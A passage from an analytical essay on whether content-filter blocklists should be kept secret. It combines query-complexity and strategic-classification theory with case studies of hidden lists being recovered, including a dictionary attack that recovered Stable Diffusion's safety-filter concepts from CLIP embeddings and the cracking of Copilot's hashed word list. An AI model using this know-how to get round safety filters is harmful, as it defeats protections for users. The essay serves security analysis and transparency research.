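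*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box access as the two ends of a scale, from no queries, where the attacker knows nothing about the particular filter, to unlimited queries, where he knows it completely. The paper gives a minimum number of queries he needs to do about as well as an attacker who has the filter itself. This minimum depends on the entropy of the filter's boundary, which is roughly how unpredictable the boundary is to somebody who hasn't seen it. An operator who trains a standard model on public data probably gains less from secrecy than one whose boundary nobody could have guessed.

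### Where language departs from the theory

Both sets of results assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses and can query any combination of their values. Nelson and colleagues admit that real attackers may not be able to query every combination, because each query has to be an actual object, such as an email, and it is generally difficult to construct an email that has a given list of feature values. This is a serious obstacle with an embedding filter, because even if the seller has the same embedding model and can calculate the point halfway between "rocket" and "seedling", there may be no sentence at that point.

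Nelson and colleagues' guarantee also generally doesn't apply to a filter with 17 concepts, because of the shape of the blocked region. Under cosine similarity, a single concept blocks a convex cone around itself, but 17 such cones together generally aren't convex. In practice, the seller might still use Nelson and colleagues' method to escape the nearest cone, then check that he hasn't entered another.

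The cost function fits language worst. Counting changed words is a reasonable measure for a spammer who adds harmless words to the end of a message, but it ignores meaning. Inserting "not" counts as one change even though it reverses the meaning, while rewriting a whole listing in fluent new words might count as thirty changes that the buyer may not mind. This can help the attacker, because he doesn't have to stay close to his original text. He can use any wording that the filter passes and buyers understand, and there may be thousands. The theorems are about the number of queries needed to find a near-optimal disguise, so they don't show that finding an acceptable one takes as many.

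They also assume a fixed filter that always gives the same answer to the same input. Lowd and Meek left open the cases of noisy and frequently retrained filters, and asked whether what an attacker knows about a filter today would still help defeat it tomorrow.

### When secrecy lowers the operator's accuracy

Secrecy also affects people who are trying to comply, and can make their behaviour harder to predict. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people adapt to, such as a bank's rule for granting loans. In the usual model, everybody knows the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the rule is secret and people have to guess it from other people's results. This is common with credit scores. In Germany, a project collected data from volunteers to try to reconstruct the credit agency SCHUFA's secret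 scoring method.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true score is at least 60. Applicants can raise their score by up to 10 points through tricks such as opening extra credit cards, so the bank sets the bar at 70. If it publishes the bar, everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach 70 and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes. If it keeps the bar secret and applicants think it is 68, those with a true score between 60 and 68 raise it to 68 and stop, and those between 68 and 70 do nothing because they believe they have already passed. A two-point error in guessing the bar therefore leads the bank to refuse everyone between 60 and 70, all of whom it wanted to lend to. If applicants think the bar is 72, only those between 60 and 62 give up, because they can't reach 72.

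In the paper the bank is "Jury" and the applicants are "Contestant". Jury chooses a rule $f$ that would be robust if everyone knew it. Contestant sees a sample of $m$ past decisions and works out an estimate $\hat f$. Each applicant $x$ then changes his details to $\Delta_{\hat f}(x)$, the cheapest change that would satisfy the estimate, as long as it costs less than he would gain. If $h(x)$ is the correct decision, Jury's error rate is

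$$\mathrm{err}(f, \hat f) = \Pr\left[\, h(x) \neq f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x)) \,\right]$$

and the price of opacity is the difference that secrecy makes:

$$\mathrm{POP} = \mathrm{err}(f, \hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f, f)$$

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy lowers accuracy whenever it changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. If the published rule is wrong 3% of the time, secrecy lowers accuracy once it changes more than 6% of decisions. It can correct at most the 3% that were wrong, so more than 3% must go from right to wrong.

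Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform, with simulated applicants. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and still lowered it by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. On artificial data with a single score, the loss started near 50 points and levelled off at about 30 as applicants saw more decisions. But they also constructed a population, a mixture of two overlapping bell curves, for which secrecy improved accuracy however much applicants had seen.

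A content filter differs from a bank in who benefits from knowing the rule. In the model, secrecy changes outcomes only by causing people to be refused who would otherwise have been accepted. The price of opacity is therefore the share of all people who are deserving and refused because of secrecy, minus the share who are undeserving and refused because of it. Suppose that out of 1,000 listings, a secret word list makes a marketplace refuse 20 from gardeners who would otherwise have reworded "rocket", and 50 from firework sellers who would otherwise have picked a word that wasn't on the list. The price is −3 percentage points, so secrecy helps. If the marketplace uses a classifier that sellers find hard to fool even when they know its concepts, the figures might be 20 and 5. The price would then be +1.5 points, and secrecy would hurt. The calculation gives wrongly refusing a listing the same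 weight as wrongly accepting one, which an operator blocking images of child abuse would not accept.

### Revealing part of the rule

An operator can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models an operator who releases true but incomplete information, and finds that this can give higher accuracy than full secrecy. The information may be enough for qualified people to pass but too little for unqualified ones. The marketplace could do something similar by telling every refused seller "if this is a plant, choose the plants category and add its Latin name". The gardener can do that easily, but the firework seller would mislead his buyers by doing it.

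In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the operator announce several possible rules and privately choose one. They assume that people change their details only if the change would satisfy every announced rule. On artificial data that suited the method, a fully disclosed rule trained to withstand gaming was right 88.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two announced rules and 99.2% with three. But accuracy was typically highest at an intermediate amount of ambiguity.

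They also found that hiding only the threshold has a limited effect. If the bank announces that the threshold is somewhere between 68 and 72, a cautious applicant aims for 72, so only those with a true score of at least 62 try. If the threshold is 70, this has the same effect on decisions as reducing the points that applicants can add from ten to eight. Their assumption that applicants are cautious is doubtful for content filters. A seller who can post again without penalty can try one wording after another, so he has no reason to satisfy every possible rule. Caution is more plausible if a refusal would get his account closed.

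*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) contains the result least favourable to secrecy. It studies an operator that updates its rule as people arrive one at a time. When the rule is secret, people respond to a weighted average of past rules, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma$ for each step back. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the operator's mistakes, compared with publishing the rule, by $1/(1-\gamma)$ or $k_{\mathrm{in}}$, depending on the circumstances. If $\gamma = 0.9$, then $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10. $k_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the largest number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same thing.

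The second factor arises because the operator learns more from a refusal when the rule is published. Someone who can see that no change will get him accepted doesn't bother to disguise himself, so the operator sees what he really is. Under a secret rule he may disguise himself in vain, and the operator can't tell which of the $k_{\mathrm{in}}$ possibilities it has just refused. Shao and colleagues' result is about the worst possible sequence of people, and it assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly. It also assumes that old rules become known, which is true of university admission scores but only partly true of a filter. Even if a marketplace never publishes its old lists, sellers remember some of what it refused last month.

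### Random answers

An operator can try to spoil the oracle by making some answers random. Suppose the marketplace lets one listed item in ten slip through. A seller who is compiling the list and tests "rocket" once has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it isn't on there. If he tests every word twice, he misses a listed word only when it slips through both times:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

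His chance of getting all 17 words is then $0.99^{17}$, or about 84%, and a third round raises it to 98%. Two rounds of single-word tests take at most 20,000 queries. The marketplace has at most doubled his work, but it now lets through a tenth of the harmful requests it could have blocked. A seller who doesn't care about the list can post the same listing repeatedly, and seven attempts give him a better than even chance of getting it through.

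The operator could instead fix the random choice for each word, so that repeating a test gives the same answer. The seller would then never find one or two of the 17 words, but the filter always lets those words through, so he could use them freely. Randomly refusing harmless listings works no better. If the marketplace refuses 1% of them, the seller ends up with about 100 false entries after 10,000 tests, and he can remove nearly all of them by testing each one again. Honest sellers would also have 1% of their harmless listings refused.

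Researchers disagree about how useful randomness is. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) added randomness to both the training and the use of a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, and reported that this made it more robust on spam and network intrusion data. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that defences designed to withstand white-box attackers should avoid randomness where possible. They found that adding randomness can make a defence less secure, and that it makes the defence's real strength harder to test. The two positions are compatible if randomness mostly hinders attackers with few attempts, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

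*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a mathematical analysis in which the defender's best policy tends to be either randomising uniformly, regardless of the effect on ordinary accuracy, or not randomising at all. Some deployed security checks randomly choose which cases to examine more closely, but this is a different measure because the other cases still go through the normal filter.

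### Closing accounts

Limiting attempts works better than blurring the answers, as long as new accounts are hard to get. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, and the marketplace closes an account after three failures. The chance of success per account is

$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. The seller will need 34 accounts on average. If a new account takes a minute and a free email address, that is an afternoon at most. If it takes a fresh phone number and a week's wait, he will probably give up. The limit does much less against a group. If two hundred sellers each use up one account, the chance that at least one of them gets through is 99.8%, and he can tell the others how he did it.

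The result also depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. A seller who learns from each refusal might have a 1% chance of success on the first attempt, 2% on the second and 4% on the third, or about 7% per account. One who keeps trying variations on the same bad idea may have almost no chance after the first failure.

Account limits also make secrecy more valuable. Suppose a seller who has the list has a 50% chance of success on each attempt. Without a limit, secrecy raises the average number of attempts needed for one success from 2 to 100, which may add only an hour or two of work. With the limit of three attempts per account, a seller succeeds with 87.5% of his accounts if he has the list and 3% if he doesn't.

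Closing accounts after three refusals can also shut out honest users. If the marketplace wrongly refuses 2% of a gardener's listings and he posts 50 a year, he has about an 8% chance of reaching three refusals and losing his account within the year. The marketplace can reduce this risk by letting old refusals expire or by having a person check before it closes an account, but a patient attacker can also wait for refusals to expire.

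## Hidden lists shipped inside a product

Closing attackers' accounts works only if the operator can see their attempts to get around the filter, which it can't do when the filter runs on their own computers. A filter that runs there must also contain whatever it needs to recognise a forbidden word or image, so developers can disguise the list but can't leave it out. Some encrypt it. Others store a value computed from each entry, such as a hash or an embedding, which is enough to check for a match but doesn't show the entry itself.

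Hashing a word hides it only if the attacker can't try all the likely words. Kumar notes in slides for a thesis defence that an exhaustive search defeats hashed identifiers, however long the hash, if somebody can list all the possible inputs in a reasonable time. Such a list is easy to make for English words and harder for web addresses.

### Stable Diffusion's 17 concepts

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022, with a filter that checks each generated picture and blacks out any it blocks. The filter's code was public but undocumented, so Rando and colleagues worked out the rules by reading it. The filter uses the same similarity rule as the marketplace's, with 17 stored concepts that each have their own threshold. CLIP, an OpenAI model for images and text, produces the embeddings, which have 768 numbers each.

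The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. They look low next to the marketplace's 0.80, but scores are comparable only within one model and one kind of comparison, here a picture against a phrase. Three more embeddings represent "special care" concepts. If a picture comes close to one of them, the filter lowers the other 17 thresholds slightly, by 0.01, and so blocks more. (The pseudocode in the paper has this condition the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

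Anyone could read the thresholds in the released files. Only the phrases were missing, because the developers had stored just the embedding that CLIP's text model produced for each one. To test guesses, Rando and colleagues needed the same version of CLIP. The developers hadn't documented which one they used, but it was named in proposed changes to the code, and OpenAI had already made that version public. The researchers built a vocabulary from the 10,000 most common English words and public lists of swear words, body parts and popular Reddit forums. They ran a dictionary attack, computing an embedding for every word and checking whether it had a similarity of 1 with any stored embedding. This took about a minute on a graphics processor that anyone can rent for less than a dollar.

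An embedding hides a phrase less well than a hash does, because an attacker can learn from a near miss. Suppose the hidden phrase is "garden rockets". The hash of "rocket" looks nothing like the hash of the phrase, but the two embeddings are close, so the attacker knows which words to build on. When no single word matched an entry exactly, the researchers looked at the ten closest words and guessed some of the phrases from those. The developers could not have removed this weakness, because the filter relies on the same closeness to recognise pictures.

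The attack recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and two of the three special care concepts. The best guesses for the other three had similarities of 0.93 to 0.95. After the paper came out, somebody told Rando and colleagues about a file published by LAION, a non-profit that releases open datasets for AI research. Nothing linked to the file and it didn't mention Stable Diffusion, but it contained the phrases in plain text. It confirmed the exact matches and supplied the three missing phrases. One of the near misses was important because the guess was about people in general, while the real entry was about children.

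All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts describe children. Nothing on the list covers violence or gore, which explains why the researchers had earlier seen violent pictures get through, even pictures of children. The special care rule didn't stop them because it only makes the filter stricter about sexual content. A company building an app on Stable Diffusion could easily have assumed that the filter covered violence, and had no documentation to check.

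In tests, the filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a swimming pool, but none when the researchers replaced his name with Joe Biden's or "a man". CLIP happens to place pictures of Trump close to one of the 17 concepts.

 

Secrecy probably didn't make this filter much harder to circumvent. The researchers' general method, which required no knowledge of the list, got sexual images past the filter with a single request about half the time. The code is also public, so anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can remove the filter. A hidden list could at most have protected services that run Stable Diffusion for their customers.

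The developers hadn't claimed otherwise. They wanted to spare users explicit content and had modest success, since anyone who opens the file sees numbers instead of crude words. But Rando and colleagues objected that hiding the words kept app developers from finding the filter's gaps and adding their own protections, and that an operator could use the same technique to hide political censorship. A plain list with a warning above it would have spared readers almost as well.

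### Copilot's 1,170 words

A year earlier, GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types, had given some grounds for the worry about politics. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that Copilot came with a list of hashes representing 1,170 words. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list stopped Copilot from responding to input or producing output that contained a listed word. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

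Hashing gave the list little protection. The code in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021) shows that each hash was only 32 bits long and had no salt, which is a random string mixed into an entry before hashing. Without salts, an attacker can hash a guess such as "rocket" once and compare the result with all 1,170 entries. If every entry had a different salt, he would have to hash the guess again for each one.

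Short hashes do create some ambiguity, because different inputs can share one. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit hashes and 209 billion strings of eight letters, so if the hashes are spread evenly, each one fits about 49 such strings. But nearly all of those are gibberish. An attacker who tests 100,000 real words against the whole list can expect only

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 1{,}170}{2^{32}} \approx 0.03$$

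accidental matches, so he can trust almost every match he finds.

Some programmers discovered entries without breaking any hashes. In an undated GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complained that the assistant stopped working in files that contained words such as "gender". One worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary database categories. Another reported the behaviour as a bug because GitHub hadn't documented it. Secrecy made it harder for these users, who weren't trying to get abusive text past a filter, to find out why the tool had stopped working.

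GitHub may have changed the filter since. Wang (2024), in *Github copilot outbound flow clarification*, quotes a Microsoft training page about a "toxicity filter" that removes harmful or offensive output. GitHub's documentation now defines content filtering as a system that scans prompts and responses for harmful, offensive or insecure content. Users can tell from these descriptions that a filter exists, but not whether it still uses the old word list.

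### A German list of web addresses

From 2005 the BPjM, a German federal agency that protects minors from harmful media, kept a secret list of websites for search engines and router manufacturers to block. Motherboard described the version for home routers, in which the router hashes the address of each requested page and blocks the page if the hash is on the list. The official reason for secrecy was that publication would give people a concentrated list of the illegal sites the agency wanted to keep them away from.

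In 2014 an anonymous hacker copied the hashed list from a router and published the addresses. In *Interview with BPjM-Leaker*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the hacker describes the work as easier than most first-semester computer science homework. The hacker says it took two evenings to extract the list and work out the hashing scheme by testing a few well-known sites that were likely to be on it. Collecting large lists of domain names to test against the remaining hashes took several months, but not many hours of work.

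The agency had made the search easier by hashing the domain name separately from the rest of the address. If there are 100 million domains to test and 1,000 likely endings for each, an attacker facing one hash of the whole address may have to test 100 billion combinations. With separate hashes, he can test the 100 million domains first, then try the 1,000 endings only on the 3,000 or so domains that matched. This takes 103 million guesses, about a thousandth as many.

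The list had about 3,000 entries, although Motherboard also mentions around 3,700. It included pornography, violence, Nazi material and pages about suicide and anorexia, but also many dead sites and others that the agency had no good reason to block. The hacker tried to visit and categorise every site, but soon gave up. According to the hacker, the entries were poor because the list was secret and outsiders could not oversee it.

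The agency had some reason to fear publication. German media regulators said that some of the addresses led to images of child abuse, though the hacker wasn't aware of any that did. The regulators threatened netzpolitik.org with a criminal complaint, and the site removed its link to the list. They also wrote to Neocities, the American company that hosted the list, which took it down while it considered its legal position. By then other people had copied the list to many other sites. The agency could use a better hash for future lists, but it couldn't withdraw the 3,000 addresses already published.

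The leak did less damage to the block itself, because the routers, like BT's filter, kept blocking the listed pages. It would have helped most anyone who wanted such material and whose router didn't use the filter.

### Encrypted lists

A program has to decrypt an encrypted list to use it, so it must also contain the key or a way to work it out. Encryption can still look safer than hashing because an attacker can't simply test likely words against the list.

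Cyber Patrol was a program that parents, schools and libraries used to block websites. Its makers kept the list of blocked sites secret even from paying customers. *The Breaking of Cyber Patrol 4* (Jansson and Skala, 2000) showed that they had protected the list with a cipher of their own invention. The key was eight bits long, so it had only 256 possible values, and the program calculated it from the size of the encrypted file. A longer key would hardly have helped, because Jansson and Skala could read the program's instructions for calculating it.

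In *Cyber Patrol break FAQ*, Skala (2001) estimated that he spent three weekends and a number of evenings over six weeks on breaking Cyber Patrol. He thought Jansson had spent about as much time, on top of some earlier work. The pair recovered the numerical addresses of all the blocked servers and the full list of blocked discussion groups. Where Cyber Patrol blocked only part of a server, they could often, but not always, identify the directory. Microsystems, Cyber Patrol's maker, said the pair hadn't really decrypted the list. Skala agreed that the recovery was incomplete but invited anyone with a copy of the program to check the results by experiment.

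They found that the list was badly maintained. Many entries were addresses that sites had since left, and the makers had probably added some sites by automated search without anyone looking at them. The category "Militant or Extremist" covered anything to do with explosions or war, including fireworks displays and groups opposed to nuclear weapons. "Cult/Satanic" included atheist sites, and the list blocked a discussion group about the novelist Philip K. Dick as drug culture. But they found no clear evidence of a political agenda, which Skala called a refreshing surprise. He opposes filtering software on principle, which makes his account more believable on this point than on some others.

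Recovering the list added little to a child's chances of getting past the filter. Peacefire, a group that campaigned against filtering software, had already spent months giving out much easier instructions for turning off Cyber Patrol. Microsystems and its owner Mattel still sued within four days of the essay's publication. Skala settled later that month, agreeing to stop distributing the essay and to sell his rights in it for one Canadian dollar. He believed he had acted legally but couldn't risk losing. By then other people had put copies of the essay on their own websites.

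TOM-Skype, a Chinese version of the chat and calling program Skype, shows that even a much better cipher may not keep a list secret. Knockel, Crandall and Saia, in *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*, decrypted the keyword lists in every version they examined in 2011. Older versions scrambled the words with simple arithmetic, which the researchers worked out by making the program load lists they had altered and watching which words it blocked. Newer versions used AES, a standard modern cipher, with a 256-bit key. Such a key is too long to find by trying every possibility, but the programmers had reused one that was already known from an earlier version.

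The older versions came with 108 words built in and downloaded a longer list of 442. The lists included sexual and religious terms, the names of dissidents and officials, news sources, and places where people planned to protest. One recent version had a separate list of 158 words, mostly about the demolition of homes in Beijing. If one of those words appeared in an incoming message, the program let the message through but sent a report to the company's server. Users could not have discovered that list by testing words in the chat window, because nothing visible happened. Knockel and colleagues could read it because the program contained everything needed to decrypt it.

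TOM-Skype's operators changed some of their lists often, which should make a leaked copy go out of date, but they sent each new list to every copy of the program, including the researchers'. Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues downloaded the lists of TOM-Skype and Sina UC, another chat program, every day for more than a year and a half (*Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*). A page at the University of New Mexico includes lists from as late as July 2014. Once somebody has broken the disguise, changing a list daily keeps each new version secret for about a day.

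A recovered list could most directly help people get past the filter here, because TOM-Skype looked for particular words. Knockel regularly posted decrypted keywords online, and told CIO, in *Skype instant messaging in China is censored, spied upon*, that users could write messages to avoid them. He didn't count how many did. Knockel and colleagues note that the makers of QQ, another Chinese chat program, hadn't encrypted their list, and hackers found it by searching the program's files for readable text.

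### Whether a better disguise would have held

Skala argues that no disguise could have kept him out of a program that ran on his own computer. He thought that even against the best possible design, people could link many computers and test trillions of web addresses in a few months. He called this "just barely" within reach, so he thought a better design would have taken him far more than six weeks to break.

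One such improvement is a hash that is deliberately slow to compute. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, trying 10,000 words takes only 17 minutes, which is too short to protect the list. Trying a hundred million domain names takes 116 days on one computer, or a little over a day on a hundred. But the filter has to do the same slow calculation for each item it checks. A tenth of a second is acceptable when somebody opens a web page, but not for every word in a chat.

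Google's Safe Browsing warns people about phishing and malware sites. According to Google's description of the protocol, the browser downloads only the first part of each hash and can ask the server for more. If this part is 32 bits long and there are a trillion web addresses, each prefix matches about 230 of them, so a match is weak evidence that a particular address is on the list. Hashes of the same length did not protect Copilot's list because there are so few words to try.

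The ambiguity is limited, because an attacker who tests only 300 million domain names has about a 7% chance of an accidental match for any one prefix, and can discard candidates that are obviously harmless. Kumar therefore calls the anonymity it provides weak. Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux (2015), in *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing*, studied how well the same ambiguity protects users, and disputed Google's claim that it could not tell which pages people had visited. The main advantage for an operator is probably that an attacker who wants certainty has to query the server, where the operator can count the queries.

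### The lists nobody cracked

| Filter | Disguise | Reported effort | Share recovered | What exposure revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Patrol, 2000 | home-made cipher with an 8-bit key | about six weeks of spare time for two people | all blocked servers and discussion groups, many directories | outdated entries and very broad categories |
| TOM-Skype, 2011 | simple arithmetic, later AES with a known key | no figure given | every list in the versions studied | protest locations and a separate surveillance list |
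| BPjM, 2014 | hashes of about 3,000 web addresses | two evenings for the scheme, then some hours over several months | no figure given | dead sites and unjustified blocks |
| Copilot, 2021 | 1,170 hashes of 32 bits, without salts | no figure given | no figure given | political terms among the offensive ones |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | embeddings of 17 concepts and 3 special care concepts | about a minute of computing, plus time to study the code | 15 of 17 and 2 of 3 exactly | sexual content covered, violence left out |

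The table doesn't show that every disguise fails, because a list that nobody has cracked leaves no report. Published cases will therefore consist of failures whatever the true failure rate is. If a hundred products contain disguised lists, and researchers attack twenty and crack five, the public hears about only the five, because people rarely write up the attempts they abandon. Jansson had put Cyber Patrol aside when he stopped enjoying the mathematics, and without Skala's help its list might have remained uncracked.

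Published cases are also biased in the other direction. Someone who cracks a list to evade the filter has good reason to keep quiet, since publication would prompt the operator to fix it. The BPjM hacker couldn't believe that nobody had cracked that list before, and perhaps somebody had without publishing it.

The effort figures are also hard to compare because they come only from people who succeeded, and those people judged difficulty very differently. Skala thought very few people in the world could have done his work, while the BPjM hacker thought anyone with basic computer knowledge could have done the hack. Their motives may have affected these judgments, since Skala had his reputation to think of and the hacker wanted to embarrass the agency.

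How long a list stays secret may depend more on how many people are interested in it than on how well it is disguised. Rando and colleagues published Stable Diffusion's concepts within about seven weeks of its public release. The BPjM's list stayed out of the news for nine years, until somebody tried to uncover it and succeeded in two evenings. In the eighth year, an operator could easily have mistaken a lack of interest for security.

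Home filtering software around 2000 gives a somewhat fairer sample, because the market was small and several people were attacking it. Skala says others had already broken many of the major products. Jansson had taken apart NetNanny and worked on CyberSitter, and Linux Today's *Cyber Patrol sues codebreakers* reports that Peacefire had decrypted the lists of X-Stop and I-Gear in the preceding weeks. Selection is a less convincing explanation when most of the well-known products in one market fail. But Jansson and Skala considered most of these programs technically poor, so the failure rate may not apply to better ones.

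Selection bias is less of a problem for the argument about how such filters work, because that argument also covers products that nobody has attacked. If a program can check a word without asking a server, anyone who has the program can use it to check any word. A list of ordinary words can therefore probably be mostly recovered with little effort by anyone with some skill and a reason to try. For web addresses, the effort depends much more on the filter's design and on how well an attacker can guess which addresses to test.

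## Hidden lists kept on a server

If the list stays on the operator's server, outsiders have no file to decrypt. They can only send material through the filter and see what happens, while the operator can watch them and change how the filter responds. Even so, outsiders have learned a good deal about several such lists, in one case partly because of an internet provider's mistake.

### CleanFeed

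BT built its 2004 filter, known inside the company as CleanFeed, in two stages to save money. Blocking a server's numerical address is cheap but crude, because most websites share a server with others. Clayton cites a count of .com, .net and .org sites in which 87% shared an address with at least one other site and 70% with 50 or more. Checking the full address of every page is precise, but the provider needs equipment that can handle all its customers' web traffic. CleanFeed therefore checked full page addresses only for traffic to servers that the first stage had marked as suspect.

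Because BT's filter treated traffic to suspect servers differently, customers could use it as an oracle to find out which servers were suspect. When a customer contacted a suspect server, BT's filtering machine replied while posing as that server, but it was much closer to the customer. Clayton found that an ordinary customer could recognise these replies, even though the list was hashed. He could identify suspect servers without requesting any pages, so he didn't risk downloading illegal images.

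Richard Clayton tested 256 neighbouring IP addresses at a Russian web-hosting company with a bad reputation, and CleanFeed diverted traffic for 17 of them. A public directory that matches IP addresses to site names listed 91 websites on 9 of the 17. It listed none for the other eight, perhaps because the sites had moved or because the directory didn't cover Russian domain names.

On a dial-up line, Clayton could test 98 addresses a second. The IWF said that a quarter of the sites it knew of were in Russia, which had about 8.3 million addresses. Testing all of them would take

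$$\frac{8{,}300{,}000}{98} \approx 84{,}700 \text{ seconds}$$

or just under 24 hours, and Clayton put the phone bill at less than £15. Testing every address in use on the internet would take about 160 days.

A list built from a scan would be less precise than the IWF's own list, because the filter's first stage deals with whole servers. The scan doesn't show which pages on a server the IWF has listed, or which of the sites sharing that server are innocent. Clayton didn't visit any of the 91 sites to check.

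### Countermeasures

BT could have defeated the scan by passing all web traffic through an extra machine before the first stage, so that every reply looked the same. One of its pay-as-you-go products seemed to do this already. But such machines were expensive, and BT was removing them from its products for marketing reasons.

A cheaper option was for BT to make the first stage coarser by diverting traffic for a whole block of 256 addresses whenever one of them was suspect. A scan of the Russian host would then have picked out all 256 addresses instead of 17. The additional ones would have been good decoys, since Clayton found that many of the sites there had similar names. The second machine would still have blocked only the listed pages, so customers would have lost nothing. Clayton thought this might be entirely practical if the filtering machines could handle the extra traffic.

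He was less impressed by the idea of diverting suspect traffic only some of the time. This would slow a scan, but he thought it "rather perverse" to defend a blocking system by making it fail occasionally. An attacker can also repeat the same test, as with the marketplace's random answers.

Clayton thought the easiest defence was to look for scans in the filtering machine's logs and disconnect the customers responsible. He expected an attacker to lose several accounts before learning how slowly to scan to avoid detection. The operator has to set the threshold for disconnection carefully, because innocent customers also visit harmless sites that share a server with a listed one.

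Clayton could not get permission to add a harmless test site to the IWF's list, so he assessed these measures mostly by reasoning. A few days after he presented the paper in 2005, Brightview, which ran several British internet providers, announced that its filter WebMinder had the same weakness and that it had made the attack "no longer effective". Brightview had changed one line of the configuration so that the filter discarded the kind of test message Clayton had used.

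Clayton altered his messages slightly and could again tell the filter from real websites, because the filter's replies still showed that they came from nearby. The new test was easier to notice, since his messages now also reached the websites' hosts. He expected that Brightview could hide this clue too, and that people would then look for others. He thought an operator could make such an attack as difficult as it liked but could not make it impossible. The defence can still be useful if the operator keeps working on it.

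### The directory problem

Someone who recovers CleanFeed's list can use it as a directory of illegal material, opening the pages through any connection that doesn't have the filter. The list may be a better guide than a search, because sites that sell pornography often have misleading names, whereas IWF analysts have looked at the pages they list. BT's customers had no way to query the list until BT built the filter. Clayton called this use of the filter "undesirable and unexpected", and wanted people to consider it when debating whether to encourage this kind of blocking.

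Not every list can serve as a directory. Stable Diffusion's 17 concepts, for example, don't lead anyone to a picture. A directory is useful only while the pages it lists still exist. The IWF found that some countries took illegal material down promptly but that other sites stayed up for a considerable time, which was part of the case for blocking them. If hosts delete such pages faster, a leak does less harm. Slowing down a scan also helps, because a list compiled over 160 days will contain many pages that have gone, while one compiled in a day is nearly current.

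### The German copyright list

German internet providers and copyright holders set up the Clearingstelle Urheberrecht im Internet (CUII) in 2021 to coordinate the blocking of piracy sites. The providers block a site by giving customers a false answer through DNS, the system that translates a site's name into a numerical address. At first, a three-person committee chaired by retired federal judges had to approve each request unanimously, and a regulator then checked it against net neutrality rules, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

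The CUII published these decisions with the domain names blacked out. It argued in heise online's *Why a student is campaigning for more transparency when blocking domains* that a public list would encourage the crimes and enable the sites' owners to take countermeasures. The first reason is a milder form of the directory problem. The second is weak because an owner only needs to look up his own domain name, which any customer of the provider can do for him.

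For some years, a provider's DNS server responded to a blocked name by pointing to the CUII's notice page, which showed that the name was blocked. In 2023 the news site heise online ended up in such a filter, and TorrentFreak (2023) reported that the notice page appeared in the site's DNS record. Anyone could check a name this way, but they had to think of it first. An early website called CUIIListe asked the public to contribute names, and closed in 2023.

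In *Exposing the CUII*, Lina (2024) describes reviving that site as a student and automating the checks. A friend then obtained the CUII's actual list of 284 domains and subdomains. Lina doesn't say how, but heise online's *39C3*, a report on a talk the two gave, traces the publication of internal lists to a provider's misconfiguration. So the list came from a leak, not from querying the filter. A script kept it up to date by querying the providers about each domain every minute.

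The checks showed that the list was badly out of date. In August 2024, 41 of 122 domains no longer led to pirated material, according to TorrentFreak's *Homebrew Transparency Portal Reveals Needlessly Blocked ‘Pirate’ Sites*. Some had expired, and others were for sale or redirected. The CUII's code of conduct requires copyright holders to look out for such cases and report them. After the press covered the errors, the providers unblocked 39 of the 41.

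Some providers also made their DNS answers less informative. Lina (2025), in *A German ISP tampered with their DNS*, says that Telekom, 1&1 and Vodafone had stopped pointing to the notice page some months earlier and now answered as if the blocked sites didn't exist. Telefónica followed in February 2025, two hours after someone on its network used CUIIListe to look up a domain that apparently belonged to Telefónica and that its own DNS servers marked as blocked. Lina's program then reported that hundreds of domains had been unblocked.

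Lina believes Telefónica meant to sabotage the site. The timing fits, but the company may also have been catching up with the other three providers. The CUII's *FAQ* describes the answers differently, saying that people who choose a blocked domain land on a page that explains the block.

Lina repaired the program in an afternoon, but the new answers make it harder to tell CUII blocks from those that providers make for other reasons, so Lina now checks domains against a list of known non-CUII blocks. The new answers may also hide outdated entries especially well, because "does not exist" is the correct answer for an expired domain and an outsider cannot notice that it is also blocked.

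The leak probably did little to increase circumvention. CUIIListe recommended using a different DNS server, which works for any blocked name, whether or not the user has seen the list. The CUII says its blocks cut visits to piracy sites by up to 80%, but doesn't compare the periods before and after the leak. Since July 2025 a court has had to order each new block, and CUII's *Orders of the Courts* now lists the blocked websites with the file numbers of the decisions. The organisation evidently now considers some publicity tolerable.

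APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) reports that Italy's regulator, AGCOM, has refused every request for the blocklist behind its anti-piracy system, Piracy Shield, but lets anyone check a single address or domain on its website. Owners who suspect that their site was blocked by mistake can look it up, but compiling the whole list this way would be tedious.

### WeChat

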